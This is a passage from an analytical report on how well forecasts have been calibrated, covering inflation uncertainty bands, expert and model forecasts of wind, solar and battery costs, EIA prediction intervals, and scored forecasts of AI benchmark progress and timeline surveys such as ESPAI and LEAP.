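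Clark, McCracken and Mertens (2020), in *Modeling Time-Varying Uncertainty of Multiple-Horizon Forecast Errors*, tested a more sophisticated model of changing volatility on forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and found that it measured uncertainty more accurately than methods that assumed a constant variance. But their results predate the inflation surge, and the six inflation outcomes since 2020 are too few to show which method gives better coverage.

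The Federal Reserve also relies on judgement, asking each participant whether uncertainty is higher than, lower than or similar to its average over the past twenty years. The answers can signal an unusual risk before any error has occurred. But they do not change the width of the published band, so readers have to decide how much to widen it.

Central banks also describe specific risks, such as a jump in energy prices, but usually without giving them probabilities. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, 2026) proposes weighting such scenarios so that together they match a statistical forecast distribution. In a simplified case where inflation is 2.3% in the baseline and 5.0% after an energy shock, a distribution with a mean of 2.57% would imply a 10% weight on the shock. The weights depend on the distribution used, so if past data make large shocks look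 too rare, the energy scenario will get too little weight.

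## Expert surveys of energy costs checked against later prices

Energy researchers often ask panels of experts what a technology such as wind or solar power will cost in ten or twenty years. These surveys resemble surveys of AI timelines more closely than inflation forecasts do, because the answers in both depend on how fast a technology improves. Enough time has passed to compare some of the experts' forecasts with actual costs.

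Researchers call this kind of survey an expert elicitation. Each expert usually gives a range as well as a central estimate, for example by naming a figure that the actual cost has only a 10% chance of falling below. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) report in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that retrospective reviews find many such forecasts seriously overconfident, with too many outcomes outside the stated ranges.

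### Experts compared with simple trends

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked expert forecasts and statistical models against observed costs in 2019. Its database includes 25 sets of expert forecasts from 2007 to 2016, but only six technologies had both expert forecasts and observed costs. The longest forecasts were made ten years ahead.

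The four statistical models were versions of two simple rules. Under Moore's law, costs fall by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, they fall by a constant percentage, the learning rate, each time cumulative production doubles:

cost = starting cost × (cumulative production / starting cumulative production)^(−b)

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

With a learning rate of 20%, a technology that costs $100 today will cost $80 after one doubling and $64 after two. A modeller can also use the scatter of past costs around the trend to calculate a range around the central forecast.

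A range from the 5th to the 95th percentile should contain 90% of outcomes. The models' ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' did. The models' medians were also closer to the observed cost for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a release from CMCC, a climate research centre with which one of the researchers is affiliated. Part of the models' advantage probably came from wider ranges. In the researchers' forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'.

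For five of the six technologies, costs fell faster than the median forecasts from either the experts or the models. This is weaker evidence of a lasting bias than the count alone implies, because if each forecast were independently as likely to be too high as too low, at least five of six would be too high 11% of the time. The misses were also not independent, since all six outcomes date from the same year and the technologies are related. Meng and colleagues suggest that policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector at once.

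The models were wrong too, so the experts' psychology cannot explain the whole miss, though it may have made their forecasts worse. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in cost within ten years. If they all fear this, their forecasts share the resulting error.

Later forecasts have missed in the same direction. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a collection of about 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks, which predicted that battery packs would cost around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Pack prices had already reached that level in 2024. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) describes many projections as still too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.

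### The wind forecasts of 2015

Two wind surveys show in more detail how experts' forecasts missed and how the experts responded. *Expert Elicitation Survey on Future Wind Energy Costs*, by Wiser, Jenni and colleagues, reports the answers of 163 experts surveyed in 2015. The survey asked about the levelized cost of energy, the price per megawatt-hour that a project must earn to cover all its costs, including financing. Each expert gave a median forecast, a low forecast with a 10% chance that costs would fall below it, and a high forecast with a 10% chance that costs would exceed it.

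*Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (Wiser, Rand and colleagues, 2021) compared the forecasts with actual costs. From 2014 to 2019, average costs fell by 28–36% for onshore wind and 28–49% for offshore wind, depending on the data source. Both fell far more than the median expert had predicted, even in the low-cost scenario. The great majority of experts underestimated the declines, so averaging their answers could not have helped much.

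The experts correctly identified larger turbines as the most important source of savings but underestimated how quickly turbines would grow. By 2019, 31% of the time between 2014 and 2030 had passed, but turbines had already grown almost half as much as the experts expected them to grow by 2030.

| Turbines | Capacity in 2014 (MW) | Actual capacity in 2019 (MW) | Forecast for 2030 (MW) | Share of expected growth achieved by 2019 |
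|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onshore, North America | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.25 | 44% |
| Onshore, Europe | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.75 | 48% |
| Offshore, Europe | 3.4 | 7.0 | 11 | 47% |

(The 2019 figure for North America is for the United States only.)

Cheap borrowing and steel also reduced costs. Experts were instructed in the survey to ignore such changes, but for onshore wind these explain a difference of only about 5% of the levelized cost. Wiser and colleagues think the experts may also have underestimated how much governments would push prices down by awarding contracts through auctions instead of paying fixed rates.

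Extrapolating historical trends would have done no better for onshore wind. Its long-term learning rate was 10–20%, whereas the cost falls from 2014 to 2019 imply a rate of 35–46%. Cumulative capacity grew by about three-quarters of a doubling over that period, so at the historical rate costs would have fallen by only about 8–15%, roughly half the actual decline or less. This is consistent with the finding that models beat experts across six technologies, because a model can have a poor central forecast for one technology and still give more reliable ranges overall.

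The more accurate experts in 2015 gave lower central estimates and left a wider gap between their median and low forecasts. A pre-selected group of leading experts was more accurate on offshore wind, but the type of organisation an expert worked for made no difference. Giving the leading experts more weight in 2020 would have changed little, because their forecasts that year were not statistically different from everyone else's.

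### How the experts revised their forecasts

Wiser and colleagues repeated the survey in 2020 and received 140 responses from 645 invitations. The median forecasts had costs falling by 17–35% by 2035 and by 37–49% by 2050, depending on the type of wind power. These percentage declines were similar to those in the 2015 survey but began from a much lower cost, so the forecasts for 2050 were 43% lower than before for onshore wind, 54% lower for offshore turbines fixed to the seabed and 45% lower for floating turbines. Berkeley Lab's *Experts Predictions for Future Wind Energy Costs Drop Significantly* (2021) summarises the change as a halving of expected costs.

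The experts updated the starting cost in their new forecasts but hardly changed how fast they expected costs to fall. For onshore wind, the new forecasts imply a learning rate of about 13%, close to the long-term average and far below the rate of the previous five years. That may be reasonable, since five fast years don't establish a new trend. But if the 2015 forecasts were wrong because experts systematically underestimate how fast costs fall, the new forecasts probably contain the same error.

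The 43% revision for onshore wind is also larger than the actual 28–36% fall in costs. Some of the difference may come from the design of the first survey, which offered a default cost for 2014 that most respondents accepted. If that default was too high, many of the forecasts built on it were too high as well. In 2020, respondents had to enter their own starting cost. The membership of the two panels also differed, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the default.

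### Would a wider range have been enough?

An example with invented forecasts shows how widening and shifting would have worked. Suppose wind power costs 100 in 2014 and the survey's median forecast for 2019 is 90, with a 10% chance that the cost is below 80 and a 10% chance that it is above 100. If the distribution is normal, its standard deviation is 7.8 and the 95% interval runs from 75 to 105. The actual cost in 2019 is 68, in line with the real decline for onshore wind. If the forecast distribution were correct, a cost that low would occur only about once in 400 forecasts.

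| Forecast for 2019 | Centre | 95% interval | Contains 68? | Error of the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 75–105 | No | 22 |
| Widened by a factor of 1.9 | 90 | 61–119 | Yes | 22 |
| Shifted down by 10 | 80 | 65–95 | Yes | 12 |

Widening the interval by 1.9, the factor Shlyakhter's method gives for physical measurements, would have been enough here. But the widened interval also allows for a 19% rise in costs, and anyone who needed a single number would still have planned for 90. In hindsight, the shifted forecast is more useful because it is closer to the outcome and its interval is narrower.

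In 2015, however, the case for shifting the forecasts was weak. In several surveys, experts had underestimated how much solar costs would fall, which suggested that forecasts of wind costs might also be too high. But offshore wind had become more expensive between 2000 and 2014, and the experts' forecasts for onshore wind were in line with its historical learning rate. A forecaster with this evidence had good reason to widen the range but little basis for choosing a shift of 10 points.

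By 2020 there was more evidence for a shift, but Wiser and colleagues emphasise uncertainty and warn that even their new range may be too narrow. That range is already wide, with costs falling by 38–53% by 2035 in the low-cost scenario, while the high-cost scenario allows for slower declines or even increases.

### Building intervals from past errors

Official energy projections provide a much longer record than the wind surveys. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes its *Annual Energy Outlook* nearly every year, with a main projection called the reference case. Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, used past editions to put intervals around new projections of 18 quantities, including fuel prices, oil production and electricity sales. The method that did best overall works as follows:

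1. Calculate the error of each past projection as projection/actual − 1. For prices, use ln(projection/actual) instead, because price errors are often lopsided. A price can be several times the projection but can't fall below zero.
2. Group the errors by horizon, so that five-year projections are compared only with other five-year projections.
3. Calculate the standard deviation of the errors at each horizon.
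4. Centre a normal distribution on the new projection and give it that standard deviation.
5. Test the method on projections that played no part in estimating the errors.

The table shows 95% intervals calculated from the standard deviations that Kaack and colleagues published for the 2016 *Outlook*. A value of 1.00 means the outcome equals the projection.

| Quantity | 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
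|---|---|---|---|
| Oil price | 0.64–1.56 | 0.32–3.10 | 0.15–6.63 |
| Natural gas price | 0.65–1.54 | 0.30–3.29 | 0.21–4.74 |
| Oil production | 0.91–1.11 | 0.79–1.36 | 0.78–1.39 |
| Electricity sales | 0.97–1.03 | 0.92–1.09 | 0.86–1.19 |

If the EIA projects a natural gas price of $5 five years ahead, the interval runs from about $1.50 to $16.50. If it projects electricity sales of 4,000 billion kilowatt-hours, the interval is about 3,680 to 4,380. A single rule, such as 20% either way, would be far too narrow for gas prices and too wide for electricity sales.

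Successive projections cover many of the same years, so one shock can affect several of the 29 errors at the five-year horizon. If the record contains only about six independent five-year periods, the estimated standard deviation has a relative standard error of about 29%.

### Did the intervals work?

Kaack and colleagues estimated the errors from 1985–2002 and tested the intervals on the *Outlooks* published from 2003 to 2014, except for 2009. They compared four methods:

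- a normal distribution centred on the projection, with the standard deviation of past errors
- a normal distribution centred on the projection, with a width based on how much the quantity itself had varied
- the actual distribution of past errors, moved so that its median matched the projection
- the actual distribution of past errors, including any past bias

They scored the methods with the continuous ranked probability score, which measures the distance between a forecast distribution and the outcome, so lower scores are better. If the outcome is 10 points from the projection, a point forecast scores 10, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 scores about 6.0, and one with a standard deviation of 30 scores about 8.3. Unlike coverage, the score therefore penalises intervals for being too wide as well as too narrow.

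The normal distribution based on past errors scored best for 9 of the 18 quantities, and it significantly outperformed the EIA's own scenarios for all 18. The EIA publishes these scenarios alongside its reference case, using different assumptions about economic growth or oil prices, for example. On average, the range between the highest and lowest scenarios contained only 13.7% of outcomes. The EIA assigns no probability to this range and typically changes only one or a few assumptions in each scenario, so the result shouldn't be read as the failure of a 95% interval. But a reader who used the range as a forecast interval would have greatly underestimated the uncertainty.

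The test also compared widening the forecast distribution with shifting it. One method kept the past bias in the distribution, which moved the centre away from the EIA's projection. It scored best for only two of the 18 quantities, coal production and residential energy use. For the other 16, the best method was one of the three that kept the centre at that projection. Correcting the reference case for its median past error also made the point forecast worse for all but the same two quantities. For example, the EIA overestimated coal prices for many years and then underestimated them, so a correction based on the earlier errors would have made the later forecasts worse.

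The EIA's projections were less accurate than an assumption of no change for 10 of the 18 quantities during the test period, so leaving the forecast intervals centred on them does not mean that they were especially good.

Unlike the Federal Reserve's root mean square error, the standard deviation does not widen the interval for a constant bias. If projections had always been exactly 20% too high, the standard deviation would be zero.

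### The oil and gas boom

New drilling methods opened up shale deposits and set off a boom in US oil and gas production after the training period ended. Kaack and colleagues note that oil production changed rapidly and systematically, and that many recent EIA projections missed this. The same development therefore caused errors in successive editions of the projections.

The training errors contained no information about the shale boom, just as the twenty years before 2021 contained too few large inflation shocks. Even the table's later intervals, which are calculated partly from errors made during the boom, put the upper limit for oil production five years ahead at 1.36 times the projection. A boom that raised output to 1.6 times the projection would be well above that limit.

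Despite the boom, the normal distribution based on past errors still scored best for both oil and natural gas production. The score only compares it with other methods, and it could outperform very narrow scenarios even if its own intervals were too narrow during the boom. Kaack and colleagues do not report what share of outcomes fell inside those intervals.

They also tried giving more weight to past errors that seemed most relevant to current conditions, but this improved the forecasts only in some cases. They acknowledge that they can't be sure the method will work on future data, because both the energy system and the EIA's models keep changing.

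### When technologies improve less than expected

Experts underestimated progress in solar, wind and batteries, but they do not underestimate it in every technology. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, experts overestimated progress in hydrogen and carbon capture. Nuclear power spread quickly in the 1970s, but its costs did not fall steadily as those of solar panels later did. *The structure of technological learning*, a paper on forecasting the cost of equipment that makes hydrogen from water, concludes that no single learning model is right for every technology.

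Researchers can check a cost forecast only if someone has built enough of the technology to establish what it costs. Technologies that became cheap are more likely to have been built on that scale than ones that stalled, so the cases researchers can check may overstate how often experts expect too little progress.

Suppose experts overestimated the future cost of five technologies by 20 points each and underestimated a sixth by 20 points. Correcting for the average error would lower forecasts by about 13 points. This would reduce the error for a technology like the first five from 20 points to about 7, but raise it to about 33 for one like the sixth.

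A forecaster could do better if she knew in advance which kind of technology she was forecasting. One clue is whether it is modular, meaning that manufacturers can make many similar units, as they do with solar panels. In the forecasts for 2030 by Meng and colleagues, the statistical models predicted lower costs than the experts did for more modular technologies and higher costs for less modular ones. This pattern suggests shifting expert forecasts down for modular technologies and up for the others, although the 2030 costs are not yet known.

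Another approach is to ask experts about a technology's characteristics instead of its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes work by Sievert and colleagues (2024), who asked experts to rate how complex a technology's components were and how much customisation they needed. The researchers then matched the ratings to the learning rates of similar technologies. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power (which uses mirrors to collect heat), the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. The result is promising, but the test covered only three technologies, and their costs were already known.

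## Forecasts of AI progress that can already be scored

It may be decades before anyone can check forecasts of when machines will outperform people at every task. But researchers have also asked forecasters about nearer events, such as the best score an AI system will achieve on a particular exam, and many of those forecasts have become checkable since 2021. They are the closest equivalent in AI to the 2015 wind forecasts.

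### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were superforecasters, generalists with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025. The institute published the scores in a paper in September 2025 and summarised the paper in a post, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

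Four of the resolved questions concerned AI systems' results on difficult tests:

- MATH consists of problems from high-school mathematics contests.
- MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, from high school to postgraduate level.
- QuALITY tests understanding of long passages of text.
- The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. AI systems reached its gold-medal standard in July 2025.

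The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to the result that AI systems achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups considered all four results unlikely, although the experts gave each at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did.

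Superforecasters and experts both expected too much progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Plants that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

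The experts were therefore more optimistic than the superforecasters about both kinds of technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The AI and climate experts were different people, but the pattern suggests that optimism about their own field, as well as knowledge of it, may have helped the AI experts do better.

Across all resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. If scores were normally distributed, an average forecaster who improved by that much would outperform about 84% of the others. Taking the median could not correct the AI forecasts in the same way, because the two groups erred in the same direction.

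Individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Even the median forecasts did not beat the trend algorithm. The algorithms had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

### A jump in mathematics scores

Forecasters were already underestimating AI progress a year before the tournament. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on four tests as of each June from 2022 to 2025. The tests were MATH, MMLU, a test of recognising actions in videos, and a test of classifying images altered to fool the system.

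| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

The forecasters considered a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us*. If 90% intervals are accurate and their errors are independent, two or more out of four will miss about 5% of the time. Hypermind also limited how wide an interval could be, so some intervals may have been narrower than the forecasters wanted. But Steinhardt separately paid another group, Samotsvety, which had no such limit. A MATH score of 50.3% in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

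The MATH result came from a single system, Google's Minerva, announced one day before the deadline. If the deadline had been two days earlier, the best published score would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too high. When progress comes in jumps this large, whether a forecast is too high or too low can depend on the exact date of the question.

The forecasts for later years were also too low, so the timing of one announcement was not the main problem. The forecasters expected 21% on MATH in 2023 and 52% (with a range of roughly 40% to 60%) in 2025. AI systems nearly reached the 2025 forecast in one year, and the best score was 69.6% by June 2023. A similar question, Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?* (2021), resolved at 94.8% in January 2025.

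On that Metaculus question, the middle half of the final forecasts ran from 92.9% to 97.2% and contained the outcome. But forecasters could update their answers until the day the question resolved, so this shows very little about what they could foresee in 2021.

Some forecasters improved quickly after the first surprise. In July 2022, Steinhardt published forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. The pooled forecast on Metaculus did slightly better than his. But Hypermind's forecasters missed again on MMLU. Their median was about 72.5%, and the outcome was 86.4%.

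Steinhardt also compared the tournament's early forecasts with these results. In the first round, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% in 2024, apparently because they had overlooked Minerva, which had already scored 50%. The best score passed 55% within a year. The AI experts may have done better partly because they heard about Minerva in time.

### Milestones from surveys of AI researchers

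The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts first ran in 2016, includes forecasts of when AI will be able to do many specific tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In 2023, each respondent was asked about four of 39 tasks and gave three pairs of a year and a probability for each task, such as a 50% chance by 2030.

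The researchers fitted a smooth distribution to each person's three answers, then averaged the distributions. This report uses the year in which the average reaches 50% as the median forecast. If these medians were accurate, about half the tasks would become possible before their forecast year and half after.

| Task | Survey | Median forecast | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2016 | About 2026 | 2021 |
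| Write a good high-school history essay | 2022 | Years away | Within months |
| Answer factual questions better than an expert, with web access | 2022 | Years away | Within months |
| Fine-tune an open-source language model | 2023 | By 2028 | Arguably 2025 |

The first three rows follow Planned Obsolescence's assessment, which credits ChatGPT and GPT-4 with the two milestones from 2022. The evidence for the fourth row is less direct. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose, is one of the tasks in RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research problems. A score of 1 matches a reference solution by human experts, and by the end of 2025 an AI system had averaged 1.13 on five of the seven problems.

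Planned Obsolescence found the 2016 forecasts reasonably well calibrated overall, because AI progressed more slowly than expected in games and robotics and faster in language and programming. Later rounds of the survey repeated 18 of the 2016 tasks, and the forecast dates moved later for 15 of them. In 2023, respondents still placed AI's ability to fold laundry in the future.

These late milestones are harder to score than the early ones. The survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within a year, even if it chose not to. A public demonstration therefore proves that a task is feasible, but some of the tasks that seem late may have become feasible without one, perhaps because no laboratory has tried them.

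The survey's answers also don't show which tasks AI can already do, because AI Impacts kept asking about all the 2016 tasks whether or not it thought AI had achieved them. Respondents did react to the language-model surprises. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median dates for the 32 repeated tasks moved an average of one year earlier. Because more than a year had passed between the surveys, the expected wait fell by over two years.

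### Short-run forecasts from 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to collect AI forecasts that it could score regularly, and plans to run it until 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly forecasts from 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

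Panelists state their own uncertainty, so the institute can separate it from disagreement among them. For example, if uncertainty and disagreement each made up half of the pooled forecast's variance, an interval based only on disagreement would be about 71% (the square root of one half) as wide as one based on both.

In an early LEAP survey, the panel greatly underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult competitive-programming problems. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on a recent set of problems, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The 2026 forecast was at least 19 points too low, and GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 forecast years early.

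Forecasts of the length of task AI can complete have also gone out of date quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a system's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, based on how long a skilled person would need. The institute asked for near-term forecasts of this measure in the eighth round of LEAP, described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, forecast the time horizon for the rest of the year. She writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that by early March her forecast already seemed clearly too conservative.

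Cotra came third among 421 people who forecast 2025 AI progress for the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the group's median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Quantity | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
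| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

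These forecasts were not consistently too low. Three of the five test forecasts were within about 7 points or 3% of the outcome, and SWE-Bench Verified improved less than expected. The largest errors about AI progress were in the forecasts for Cybench and revenue, which were both too low. The revenue forecast started from a figure that was several months old, but even tripling a corrected figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

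The respondents were not typical AI experts. Most had found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or posts on X, and half expected machines to be able to do every task by 2030. That half scored about as well as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy was also uncorrelated with beliefs about long-run risks. Both findings make it hard to use short-run scores to pick the best long-range forecasters.

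Respondents' explanations for their Cybench forecasts show one way that errors can become shared. Many thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a cybersecurity test because publishing them would attract scrutiny.

Other short-run questions are hard to score even after the event. LEAP asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test that compares human and AI predictions of real events. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute warns that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate their current performance. Many of the systems' confidence intervals also overlap. Even parity would not resolve LEAP's question, which asks when AI would do better. Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in superforecasting, objects in *What Superforecasters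 Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's summary of the forecasts left out nuance in the full report.

LEAP's question about general AI progress has a different problem. Panelists estimated what share of the panel would say in December 2030 that events most closely matched a slow, moderate or rapid scenario. On average, experts expected 23% to choose the rapid one. The institute reworded its report after readers pointed out that this is a forecast of a vote share, not a 23% probability of rapid progress.

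### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Forecasters have also overestimated AI progress, though their underestimates have received more attention. In Steinhardt's contest, systems did worse than predicted at classifying altered images. Several ESPAI tasks in games and robotics have taken longer than the researchers surveyed in 2016 expected.

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved Metaculus questions about AI, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that these older forecasts were also biased toward faster progress. Anyone who corrected for that apparent bias in 2021 would have lowered their forecasts just before language models exceeded them.

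*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates sharply. Its authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, later graded their predictions for 2025 and concluded that progress had been slower than the scenario predicted. This counts against the pace they described, but it does not show that their central forecasts were equally wrong, because a scenario follows only one possible path. Epoch AI notes that Lifland's own median for artificial general intelligence was around 2031 when he discussed his timelines publicly.

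The grading is useful because *AI 2027* already predicted very fast progress. Its predictions for 2025 overestimated progress, which suggests that not every group underestimates it as forecasters did in 2021 and 2022. Shifting those predictions toward still faster progress, to correct for the tournament's misses, would have made them worse.

### How many independent surprises there were

All four of the tournament's AI results depended on how quickly language models improved, so they are not four separate tests of the forecasters. Steinhardt found that the record scores on both MATH and MMLU in 2023 were achieved with GPT-4. Epoch AI suggests that scores on different benchmarks rise together because they reflect the same underlying capability.

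How surprising the results were depends greatly on whether the four outcomes were independent. If they were, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' a chance of about 1 in 500. At the other extreme, suppose that any progress in language models fast enough for olympiad gold also guaranteed the other three scores. The chance of all four would then equal the chance of the gold medal alone, which superforecasters put at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%.

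If the results were independent, the outcomes would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. If the results shared one common cause, the outcomes would be less than four times as likely, which is only modest evidence that the experts were better forecasters of AI.

The same reasoning limits any estimate of bias. If each forecast was a normal distribution, a result with a 9.3% chance of being reached or exceeded lies 1.3 standard deviations above the centre. Averaged over the four tests, the outcomes were 1.4 standard deviations above the superforecasters' centres and 0.75 above the experts'. The table gives 95% intervals for the lasting bias behind those averages, assuming the forecasters stated their uncertainty correctly. Positive numbers mean the forecasters expected too little progress.

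| Correlation between errors | Effective number of tests | Superforecasters' bias | Experts' bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 0.4 to 2.4 | −0.2 to 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | −0.1 to 3.0 | −0.8 to 2.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.4 to 3.2 | −1.1 to 2.6 |
| 1 | 1.0 | −0.6 to 3.4 | −1.2 to 2.7 |

Only the superforecasters' interval excludes zero, and only if the errors are assumed to be fully independent. If the correlation between errors was 0.5 or more, the tournament alone is not enough to tell whether forecasters consistently underestimate AI or were unlucky this once.

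The correlation was probably high but below 1, because language models improved in more than one way. GPT-4's gains on MMLU came mainly from scale. Later systems improved by being trained to reason at length before answering. One of them, OpenAI's o3, raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% in December 2024. Olympiad gold came after this second advance, which a forecaster could have missed even after correctly predicting GPT-4's gains.

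Repeated misses by forecasters who already knew about the earlier ones are stronger evidence of bias than several misses in one tournament. The LEAP panel underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro three years after the MATH surprise, and Cotra's forecast for 2026 was too low within two months. But the AI Digest's respondents came close on most tests in 2025, and *AI 2027* overshot. The evidence suggests that broad expert panels tend somewhat to underestimate how well language models will do on tests, but the evidence that forecasters in general do so is much weaker.

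An error in test scores also doesn't translate into a fixed number of years. Minerva raised the record score on MATH from 7% to 50% in a day, whereas gains near the top of a test can be slow. The forecasts scored so far also don't cover all kinds of work equally. Most of the large underestimates concern text, code and mathematics, while forecasts of machines that can do every task also depend on robotics, where progress has been slower than researchers expected in 2016.

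## Surveys of AI timelines and the biases respondents may share

Nobody can yet score a forecast of when machines will be able to do all human work. The longest-running survey of such forecasts is ESPAI, which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It has enough respondents to limit sampling error to a few years, but changing the question can move the pooled date by decades.

### How the survey works

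AI Impacts invites every researcher who published at leading AI venues the year before and whose address it can find, rather than picking experts by reputation. It drew on two conferences in 2016 and 2022, and on five conferences and a journal from 2023. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 replied. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), Katja Grace, who leads the survey, explains that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts also sent many reminders and paid respondents, typically $50.

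Each respondent answers only some of the questions, chosen at random. Two of them ask when machines will outperform people at everything:

- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines can do every task without human help, and do it both better than people and at lower cost.
- Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when it would be possible, for every occupation, to build machines that outperform people and cost less.

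In both cases, respondents should consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. They should also ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service.

The questions come in two forms, each given to a random half of respondents. In the fixed-probabilities form, respondents give the number of years until the chance of HLMI reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years form, they give the chance that HLMI will arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way, each person supplies three points on a curve that rises from 0% towards 100%.

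The researchers fit a gamma distribution, which has a long right tail, to each person's answers. For example, the median answers to the fixed-probabilities question in 2023 were 5, 20 and 50 years. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 17 years fits these answers well, reaching the three probabilities after about 5, 20 and 53 years.

Finally, they average the curves. If three respondents put the chance of HLMI by 2045 at 10%, 50% and 90%, the pooled chance is 50%, and 2045 is the pooled 50% date.

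### The dates and their sampling error

AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 2024 dates below come from Portfolio, a Hungarian news site that reported the results.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
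| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

(Grace and colleagues give 2060 instead of 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 survey.)

The sampling error of the HLMI date is easy to bound. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question, and each probability lies between 0 and 1, so the standard deviation of their answers for any given year cannot exceed 0.5. The standard error of the average is therefore at most 0.5/√1,714, or 1.2 percentage points, and the 95% interval is at most ±2.4 points.

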